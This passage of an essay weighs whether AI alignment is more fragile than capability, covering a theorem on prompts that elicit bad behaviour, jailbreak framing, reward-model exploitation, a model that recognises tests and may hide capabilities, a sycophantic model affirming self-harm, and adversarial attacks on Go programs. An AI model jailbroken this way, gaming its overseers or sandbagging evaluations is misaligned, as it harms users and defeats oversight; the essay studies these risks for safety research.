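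Treating the model as a mixture of two components is harmless, because any distribution can be written that way. The theorem depends on two stronger assumptions. The first is that the bad component has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. The second is that the two components stay distinguishable. On average, each new sentence of text from the bad component must favour that component over the good one by more than a fixed amount $\beta$, which Wolf and colleagues measure as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With $\beta=5$, a typical sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about 150.

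Given these assumptions, for any margin $\epsilon$ above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Its length in sentences need be no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

The prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making the bad component much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a component with a weight of one in a billion requires about five sentences, and one with a weight of one in a trillion requires just over six. Sampling several replies and keeping the best-behaved one is a similarly weak defence, because choosing among 1,000 replies adds only about 1.4 sentences to the guaranteed length.

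The theorem shows that a prompt can lower the average score, but only to about $\gamma$. It does not show that a prompt can make bad behaviour almost certain. A commenter on Andréoletti's post made that claim at first, then withdrew it after rereading the paper. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1 and $\gamma$ is −0.2, the theorem guarantees bad sentences only about 60% of the time. The guarantee approaches certainty only if the bad component is itself almost always bad.

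The theorem also doesn't apply to a model just because it has a tiny chance of producing a bad sentence. It requires the model to have a component that stays bad on average after every prompt. Occasionally writing a bad sentence by accident and then carrying on normally would not give the model such a component. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point, because it refers to any behaviour with a finite probability "within the limits of this framework", but the paper gives those limits only later.

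Wolf and colleagues also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They could not extract its true bad component, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used text from that copy as a substitute. A few sentences of this text made the original model's average score negative on agreeableness, the behaviour they tested. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment gives the theorem some practical relevance, but being disagreeable is very different from helping with a nerve agent. The theorem also concerns a frozen model on its own. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard, and they recommend methods that intervene while the model is running.

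The proof does not require the bad behaviour to be harmful. One could score every true statement +1 and every false statement −1. If the model had a distinguishable component that kept making false statements after any prompt, the same proof would show that some prompt brings it out. Models learn from a lot of confidently mistaken writing, so such a component is at least plausible. Wolf and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about wrong answers, but it follows from their definitions.

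The theorem supports parity less well than it first appears to, because it allows any text as a prompt. A prompt that brings out false statements might in effect be a request to play someone who gets everything wrong. A model that complied would still have its skill, just as a good pianist can still play well after acting the part of a bad one. An attack on skill is fair only if the model is still trying to answer correctly.

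### Shared vulnerability is not equal vulnerability

Even where the theorem applies to both harmful and wrong answers, one kind may be much easier to produce than the other. Suppose both come from components with a weight of one in a billion, but $\beta$ is 5 for harmful answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. With the same $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of about five sentences can produce the harmful answers and that one of nearly 500 can produce the wrong ones. Both behaviours would be breakable in principle, but jailbreaks would still reveal a special weakness in alignment. If the values of $\beta$ were swapped, skill would be the weaker of the two.

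Some jailbreaks may also lack a close counterpart in skill. *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* separates attacks that recombine a system's generally useful abilities in pathological ways from attacks that exploit what its training left unspecified. The first kind can work on any capable system, including a person, and fits the parity view well. The post's example of the second kind is a user who asks for bomb-making instructions because someone has threatened to kill them otherwise. Training on ordinary questions may not settle what the model should do there, whereas adding a similar story to an arithmetic problem would not change the correct answer.

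Wolf and colleagues found a hint that alignment training might itself create a difference. They estimated $\beta$ to be about five times larger in a model trained on human feedback than in the same kind of model without that training. They conjecture that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would make it easier to bring out with a prompt. A bad component with starting weight $\alpha$ reaches about the same weight as the good one after $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. If $\beta$ rises fivefold, a starting weight of one in 100 would have to fall to one in 10 billion to keep that number of sentences the same. Wolf and colleagues did not measure whether training a model to give correct answers has the same effect on its wrong ones.

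## The case for holding alignment to a stricter standard

A third view holds that the standard should stay stricter for alignment than for capabilities, because the worst thing a system might do matters more than its worst mistake at a task. Navaie's advice that alignment research should bound the worst case fits this view. The parity view instead calls for equal attacks on skill and on refusals.

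### What a rare failure can cost

Suppose an AI assistant does a billion tasks a year. It makes an ordinary mistake on 2% of them, and each mistake costs 10 dollars to fix. Once in every 100 million tasks, it helps a person do serious harm, at an average cost of a billion dollars. The expected loss from $N$ tasks, with a failure rate of $p$ and a cost of $c$ per failure, is $Npc$.

| Kind of failure | Rate | Failures per year | Expected loss per year |
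|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 1 in 50 | 20 million | 200 million dollars |
| Help with serious harm | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 10 billion dollars |

The assistant's average-case score is 0.98 for skill and 0.99999999 for alignment, yet its alignment failures cause losses 50 times as large. The losses would be equal only if the assistant helped with serious harm once in 5 billion tasks.

No ordinary test could confirm a rate that low. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand tests without a failure put the rate below 0.3%, and putting it below one in 5 billion would take about 15 billion tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process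 billions every day.

Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by forecasting. Many queries that a model usually refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for each test query, then use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest chances in a much larger set. The chance of at least one harmful answer then follows from the formula for repeated tries, with a different failure rate for each query. Their forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, so a persistent human might succeed more often.

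Expected loss is still an average, even though it gives severe failures more weight. High stakes are therefore a reason to look much harder for rare failures, but they don't by themselves justify scoring a system on its worst input. Worst-case scoring is justified only when someone is searching for that input. If an attacker can reliably find the one task in 100 million that goes wrong, the failure is no longer unlikely, however rare it is among ordinary tasks.

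Capability failures can also have high stakes. A model that miscalculates a drug dose may kill a patient, while a chatbot that uses exclamation marks after being told not to has failed at alignment but done almost no harm. The argument from high stakes therefore supports a stricter standard for harmful failures of either kind.

### When something is searching for the failure

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) tries to separate the different reasons people often have for assuming the worst about AI. The clearest case is when something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden catches, the AI will probably come up with a catch they miss. Although only a tiny share of possible proposals would be devastating, the AI is deliberately choosing from that share.

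Training, by contrast, isn't adversarial. It might produce a misaligned model because most of the models it could produce are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common the misaligned models are, not on whether any exist. Shlegeris admits that he confused this situation with the adversarial one until shortly before writing the post.

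Other reasons concern what to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. A researcher might also concentrate on scenarios where extra progress would make the most difference. Shlegeris suggests modelling the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $q$, as a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of how far progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when $q$ is 50% but about 0.01 when $q$ is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises $q$ about 25 times as much when $q$ is 50% as it does at either extreme. So someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably study worse scenarios without expecting them to happen.

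Jailbreaks involve an adversary because people are looking for them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that AI systems will also act as adversaries towards the systems that oversee them. Developers often train a main system with the help of another AI, such as a reward model. Training pushes the main system towards outputs that score well, including any bad outputs that the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the main system doesn't intend it and isn't very sophisticated. The essay notes that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, and that one trained system fooled human judges into thinking it had grasped an object.

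To limit the problem, developers usually penalize the main system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that it starts out giving output $y$, let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for that output, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result of training is a system that gives $y$ with probability

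$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose one output in a million is gibberish that the reward model scores 10 points above all other outputs, which score equally. After training, gibberish makes up about 2% of outputs with $\beta=1$ and 99.8% with $\beta=0.5$. The outputs that exploit the reward model's flaw are equally rare before training in both cases, but a weaker penalty allows a harder search for them.

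Not every training method creates this pressure. FAR.AI considers the risk lower for imitation learning, in which a system copies human demonstrations but reaches only about human performance. Tools that audit a finished system give it less direct reason to cheat, but developers are unlikely to discard an expensive system because it failed one check. If they adjust the training and try again, the system gets several chances to evade the tool. These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgments.

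Collecting new human ratings during training also helps. The reward model then only has to be accurate about the outputs the current system tends to produce, and people can correct it when the system finds a flaw. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts this but warns that the system may find flaws faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool people too.

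This is a good argument for a strict standard, but mainly for the overseer. A reward model that overrates gibberish shows a failure of skill, much as the image classifier did when it misjudged the panda. FAR.AI is less worried about flaws in the main system, and concedes that an aligned but exploitable system "would not necessarily pose a danger". If this is right, developers need overseers that are skilled even in the worst case to get alignment at all.

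### Whether good values have to survive a search

A similar search could take place inside a single agent. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant describes an agent with a value function, which rates outcomes, and a planner, which looks for the highest-rated plan. Suppose the agent is meant to make diamonds, but its value function would also rate certain fakes highly. The planner will tend to find plans for making the fakes, so on this account the agent's own planner is an attacker on its values.

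Another participant replies that a sensible agent would not plan this way. It chooses what to think about as well as what to do, and its training has rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds, such as studying geology. It has no reason to look for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. It can see that asking someone for the most convincing plan would be a poor way to get diamonds. The agent's values guide its search for plans, so they don't have to withstand a search for ways to exploit them.

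A restaurant owner who cares only about passing hygiene inspections has a reason to learn what the inspector overlooks. An owner who wants a clean kitchen has no such reason, and can do well with an imperfect idea of cleanliness. That owner will still make mistakes, but won't look for ways to make them.

The first participant answers that changed circumstances could expose a flaw. If a new kind of fake became easy to make after the agent's release, making it might seem to the agent an obvious way to get diamonds. The other participant thinks this shows only that the agent could exploit the flaw, not that it would. Much depends on how the agent comes up with plans. An agent that searches widely for the highest rating would probably find the fakes, while one that builds on methods that have worked before would come across them mostly by accident.

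The reply rebuts the claim that good values must withstand every possible input. It is less reassuring about an agent trained to pursue high ratings, since that agent does have a reason to look for flaws. It also doesn't cover attacks from outside. The post that opened the discussion accepts that ChatGPT's rules must withstand attack because some users try to break them. FAR.AI notes that good intentions are not enough if others can trick a system into acting against people's interests.

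### Measuring with caution

When a skill is dangerous, evaluators look for the most a model can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model needs safeguards, and uses red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, to find out whether they are good enough. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, urges companies to publish both kinds of result. A model may look safe only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and a more knowledgeable successor with the same safeguards might not be safe.

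FAR.AI demonstrated the idea on some older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When FAR.AI turned the questions into realistic harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with less than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made the two models look about equally risky.

A single success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill, and a single failure is enough to show that a safeguard can break, so it is cautious to score dangerous skills by their best results and safeguards by their worst. But the same caution would mean scoring useful skills by their worst results whenever people depend on them. An engineer who uses a model to check the calculations for a bridge, for example, should worry about its worst answers. Caution therefore does not justify the custom of reporting average or best results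 for such skills.

Even cautious testers may never come across a model's worst behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o was too eager to please. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

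Tests of dangerous skills can also score a model too low, because a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for such behaviour, concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of Claude 4.6's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Evaluators can partly compensate by testing versions without refusal training, giving models access to tools, or making small changes to the models' internal workings. But Bengio and colleagues think established methods cannot estimate worst-case risks with high confidence.

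### Deciding on a release and comparing two properties

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often its safeguards fail under realistic attack and how much harm those failures could do. If a model refuses 96% of harmful requests in ordinary use but only 30% under attack, that may be reason enough to hold it back, regardless of how well it solves mathematics problems.

To tell whether alignment generalizes less far than skill, we need to know how much an equal attack lowers the mathematics scores. A drop of only a few points would support Andréoletti's view. A drop of more than the 66 points lost on refusals would mean that refusals hold up better than mathematical skill. The company should make the same decision about release in either case.

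Shlegeris reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to ask separately when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on situations where they do. High stakes can justify concentrating on refusals because they make each failure more harmful, even though they don't make refusals more fragile. A company can therefore be right to demand near-perfect refusals even if the model's skills would fail just as easily.

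### Jailbreak resistance as a security property

It may also be a mistake to treat resistance to jailbreaks as part of alignment. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines *capability control* as setting hard limits on what a system may do, even under attack. Alignment, as the paper uses the term, depends heavily on context, since information that is fine to give in a classroom may be unethical to give elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, would apply in every context.

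Developers can impose such limits by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to suppress or forget what it has learned, or putting filters and other controls around the finished model. These methods can improve a system's resistance to jailbreaks without improving its aims. A model that lacks information about pathogens can't help an attacker make one, whatever its aims, and an external filter can block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give.

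One objection is that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that developers need a backstop in case alignment fails. Another objection is that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove. They accept that removal is difficult and that a model might reconstruct the knowledge from harmless facts, but argue that making attacks harder would still stop most realistic attackers.

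Renaming jailbreak resistance doesn't answer Andréoletti's argument. Siddiqui and colleagues would apply hard limits to requests for help with nerve agents or with hacking hospitals, and Marks's reply to Belrose and Pope still applies to a model that complies with such requests. The distinction is more useful for requests whose harm depends on who is asking, because a model that believes a false story about the user may have decent values but bad information.

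Some skills need the same security. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to banking tools, where improper use would be catastrophic whether the agent had bad aims or failed to recognize a forged instruction. They recommend controls outside the model, such as tracking which information came from an untrusted source and restricting access to the bank account accordingly. In some cases these controls give a firm guarantee, provided the sources are correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted.

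A fraud detector's average score can be badly misleading, because fraudsters can keep changing their methods until one gets through. A program that plays a competitive game has a similar problem, since its opponent may steer the game towards the situations it handles worst.

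## Superhuman Go programs under attack

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human, so they are a good test of whether great skill holds up against an opponent who looks for weak spots. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White gets a few extra points for moving second.

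KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It learned by *self-play*, which means that it played tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a *policy*, which gives each move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from the current position. Each *visit* follows one line of play to a new position, has the network judge it, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. In simplified form, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest

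$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is its policy probability, $n(c)$ is its number of visits, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely examined. On the opponent's turns, the search picks moves in the same way from the opponent's side. In training, the policy learns to imitate the results of the search, and the value learns to predict who wins.

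Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

### What it means to exploit a player

A player's *exploitability* is how much better its worst possible opponent does against it than a perfect player would allow. Let $p(a,k)$ be the chance that player $a$ beats player $k$ when they take each colour equally often and no game can be drawn. A perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, so the exploitability of $k$ is

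$$e(k)=\max_a\,p(a,k)-\tfrac12.$$

A player $k$'s exploitability, $e(k)$, runs from 0 for a perfect player to 0.5 for one that some opponent always beats. The player's worst-case score is $\tfrac12-e(k)$. Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but results against any single opponent give a lower limit. If one opponent beats KataGo in 97% of games, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47.

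There was some reason to expect a low figure, because idealized forms of self-play provably produce a player that nobody can exploit, and ordinary self-play should at least expose the weaknesses that are easy to find. But perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo was bound to have some weaknesses.

A version of KataGo trained for longer could beat the original, so Wang and colleagues measured how much computation it took to find an attack as well as how often the attack won. They wanted an *adversarial policy*, a player trained only to beat one particular opponent. The sign of such a policy would be a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary.

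### Training an opponent for a single victim

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller adversary network to play against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Another group's attack, developed at about the same time, inserted two extra moves into the game, forcing KataGo to continue from a position it might never have chosen.

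The adversary trained much as KataGo had, but it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent would reply as the searching player would, so the player rejects any trap that it would avoid itself. With KataGo's network, the adversary could find the traps that KataGo would fall into.

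The third change was a curriculum that trained the adversary against increasingly strong victims. The adversary started with random play, so it would have lost every game against the finished KataGo. It first played earlier versions from KataGo's training and moved to the next once it was winning more than half its games. For the second of the two attacks described below, the last stages also gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

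The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early under a standard set of computer rules. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the large area that KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules, KataGo had to capture them before the game ended, or the empty points around them would not count as its own. KataGo passed without doing so, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

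This attack beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training that used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It stopped working once KataGo searched with about 32 visits per move. KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, so its losses can't be dismissed as a technicality of following human etiquette. KataGo's network also misjudged the positions under those rules. In a sample of 250 games, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them.

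Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to stop it from passing when that could still change the result. After the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, they trained a new adversary.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary sets up a small group for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, gradually taking away its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would see, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the whole ring and wins. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

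The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it searched 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than the best humans. The adversary also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness. The unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of games with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at that level, so its true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

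Training this adversary took an estimated 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with only 7.6%, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the 14% to about 10%.

The adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server and settled at roughly a beginner's rank. It may have done slightly worse against people because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

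Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which also play at a superhuman level. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the adversary predicted the programs' moves using a network that wasn't theirs.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In another game, Pelrine gave the server's program nine extra stones at the start and still won, although a human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone.

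Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, needed a head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means. He won their July 2026 match by two games to one. In the deciding game, he received a two-stone advantage and five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong. The report describes a steady contest for territory without fierce fighting. By contrast, someone who knew the trick could give KataGo a much larger head start and still win, though the comparison is rough because the programs and conditions differed.

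### What more search can repair

More search should help, because a program that looks far enough ahead will reach the capture of its own ring. To test this, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. Training against deeper search produced better-hidden traps. In games that the older adversary won, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Given a billion visits, KataGo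 still chose a losing move in all five.

The network's misjudgment also affects the search. If the network gives a rescue move a low probability and the alternatives a 99% chance of winning, the formula above makes KataGo unlikely to examine the rescue. The estimates change only when the search happens to reach the disaster. During play, the evidence of the mistake arrives too late for the kind of self-correction that Bushnaq expects of capable systems.

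More search partly protects KataGo from the attack. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, lowered the adversary's win rate against the unpatched KataGo from 97% to 72%. The benefit of search may be larger than this result suggests, because KataGo ran the larger search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

### Three attempts to train the weakness away

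In December 2022, after learning of the attack, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary almost every time, even with little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring but carried out the attack slightly differently.

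Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence over a longer period and tested two others. KataGo had continued to train on hand-made positions, and the share of such games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the strongest network from the end of 2023. One used another ring, and the other found a different trick, the "gift" attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

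Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten KataGo in 2023 and trained it further against the new network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This extra training used less than 1% of the computation used to train the new network, although the adversary's training in total used 9%.

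The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary for 18% of its games and against itself for the rest, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier adversaries with modest search, but at 4,096 visits it lost 59% of games to the last adversary, which had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary without using any of the intermediate versions. It too found a ring attack, winning 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

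This defence made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the hardened version lost 66% of its games against the version it had started from. The attacking side of the arms race used 18 times as much computation as the defending side, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original adversary had never played it but won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

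The table shows the new adversaries' results. The last column compares each adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the training of the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
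| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
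| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% in the last row is misleadingly high because the transformer was trained only briefly, and most of the adversary's computation had gone into learning to beat the original KataGo. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer did.

### Why the defences did not generalize

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took few resources, but the protection did not extend to slightly different attacks. The successful rings varied in their size, their position and especially the shape of the small group inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the inner group works against every such ring. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

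Wu suggested that the network may calculate whether a group is safe locally, by passing information from each point to its neighbours, and that this method may fail on larger groups. A ring could plausibly confuse such a calculation, because information about the same liberties can travel round it in both directions and be counted twice. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about Leela Zero's network, someone who appears to be Wu adds that when a network counts too many liberties, the effect may vary with the surrounding position. That would fit the way small changes to the ring got past KataGo's training.

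Wang and colleagues found some traces of the problem inside KataGo by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network's internal signals were similar up to its 25th layer, but a few diverged sharply in the 26th. Training against the attack changed these signals too. These findings show where the network handles rings differently, but not why it misjudges them.

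The vision transformer had the same weakness without using convolutions, which is evidence against convolution being the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. If neither copy of KataGo detects that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture one, and no game will reveal the mistake, though both copies can keep improving at everything else.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that complicates both explanations. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the attack had a 70% chance of succeeding against the purely convolutional network and a 24% chance against the one that also contained transformer layers. So the weakness can arise without self-play, and the network's design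 affects how severe it is. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the improved network, and one might well succeed, as new adversaries did against earlier defences.

A shortage of training examples could explain all of these results. Strong human players presumably see the danger to a ring and avoid it, while copies of KataGo never learned to threaten one, so either kind of game would contain few captured rings. A transformer might need fewer examples than a convolutional network to learn that a ring can be captured, but it would still need some. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to produce new attacks so that a program could learn from many more of them. Neither idea has yet produced a Go program that withstands a newly trained adversary.

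### How far the result reaches

KataGo lost these games fairly, to opponents who made only legal moves under rules on which it had trained. An amateur could have saved the positions it lost. Its record against ordinary human opponents did not reveal this weakness. If it normally beats them almost every time but wins less than 3% of games against the adversary, its loss from the attack, $L=A-W$, is about 0.97. That is as large as the loss from a very successful jailbreak, but a jailbreak defeats refusal training, which KataGo does not have.

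It is less clear how far these results apply to skills other than Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, because a single misjudged group can decide a game and the adversary has a hundred or more moves to prepare its trap. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should if anything be a favourable case for robustness, because the programs are so strong, each turn offers a limited choice of moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. But the failures of the different programs are not independent evidence, because most of them share much the same design and training method. Another team's attack on a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo adapted, also succeeded in 65% of games at 800 visits. This confirms that the problem extends beyond KataGo, but not that it extends beyond this way of training.

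KataGo was also a fixed target. A human who lost to the ring attack would probably be wary of rings in the next game, but a frozen network can lose in the same way a thousand times. The experiments show only that humans don't have this particular weakness. They may have comparable ones, since nobody can play a million practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion to find out. A released language model is also fixed until its developer updates it, so Go is a reasonable comparison for jailbreaks in this respect. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning while under attack might be harder to exploit.

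The programs attacked are also now old. KataGo was still being trained in 2026, and it released a much larger network in April of that year. KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025) mentioned continuing training to fix blind spots. KataGo has since released transformer-based networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. There appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against any of the 2025 or 2026 networks. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not try the larger type that KataGo introduced that month. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, so newer networks may be considerably harder to exploit.

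Defences have already increased the compute that attacks require, especially when KataGo also searches deeply. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that enough further training would eventually make a successful attack computationally infeasible. The weakness was hard to find even in the original KataGo. People had played with the program since 2019 without exploiting it, as far as Wang and colleagues know, and the adversary needed about a million training games and had to consult KataGo's network throughout. Someone who thinks alignment is more fragile than capabilities can fairly contrast this with how quickly people find jailbreaks, although people also search much harder for those. Once the adversary had found the ring attack, a person could learn it from game records and use it against other programs without consulting their networks.

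## Language models on slightly altered problems

Researchers have also looked for weak spots in language models' mathematical skill, usually by altering problems that the models can solve. Most of these tests are much milder than the attack on KataGo. A tester may randomly change a problem's names and numbers, or add an irrelevant clause. An attacker would instead try many changes to the same problem and keep whichever one made the model fail. Only the attacker's search is a worst-case test, although people cite results from all of these methods as evidence that models are brittle.

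Suppose a tester applies a fixed rule $g$ to every problem, such as adding a sentence about the weather. The score on the altered problems is

$$A_g(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(f,g(x))\big],$$

which is still an average. An attacker who may use $g$, or anything more damaging, can lower the score at least as far, so $W(f)\le A_g(f)$. A low score on the altered problems therefore means a low worst-case score, while a high one leaves the worst case open. Even a low score proves this only if each altered problem still has the answer in the tester's key, which is surprisingly hard to guarantee.

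### New names and numbers

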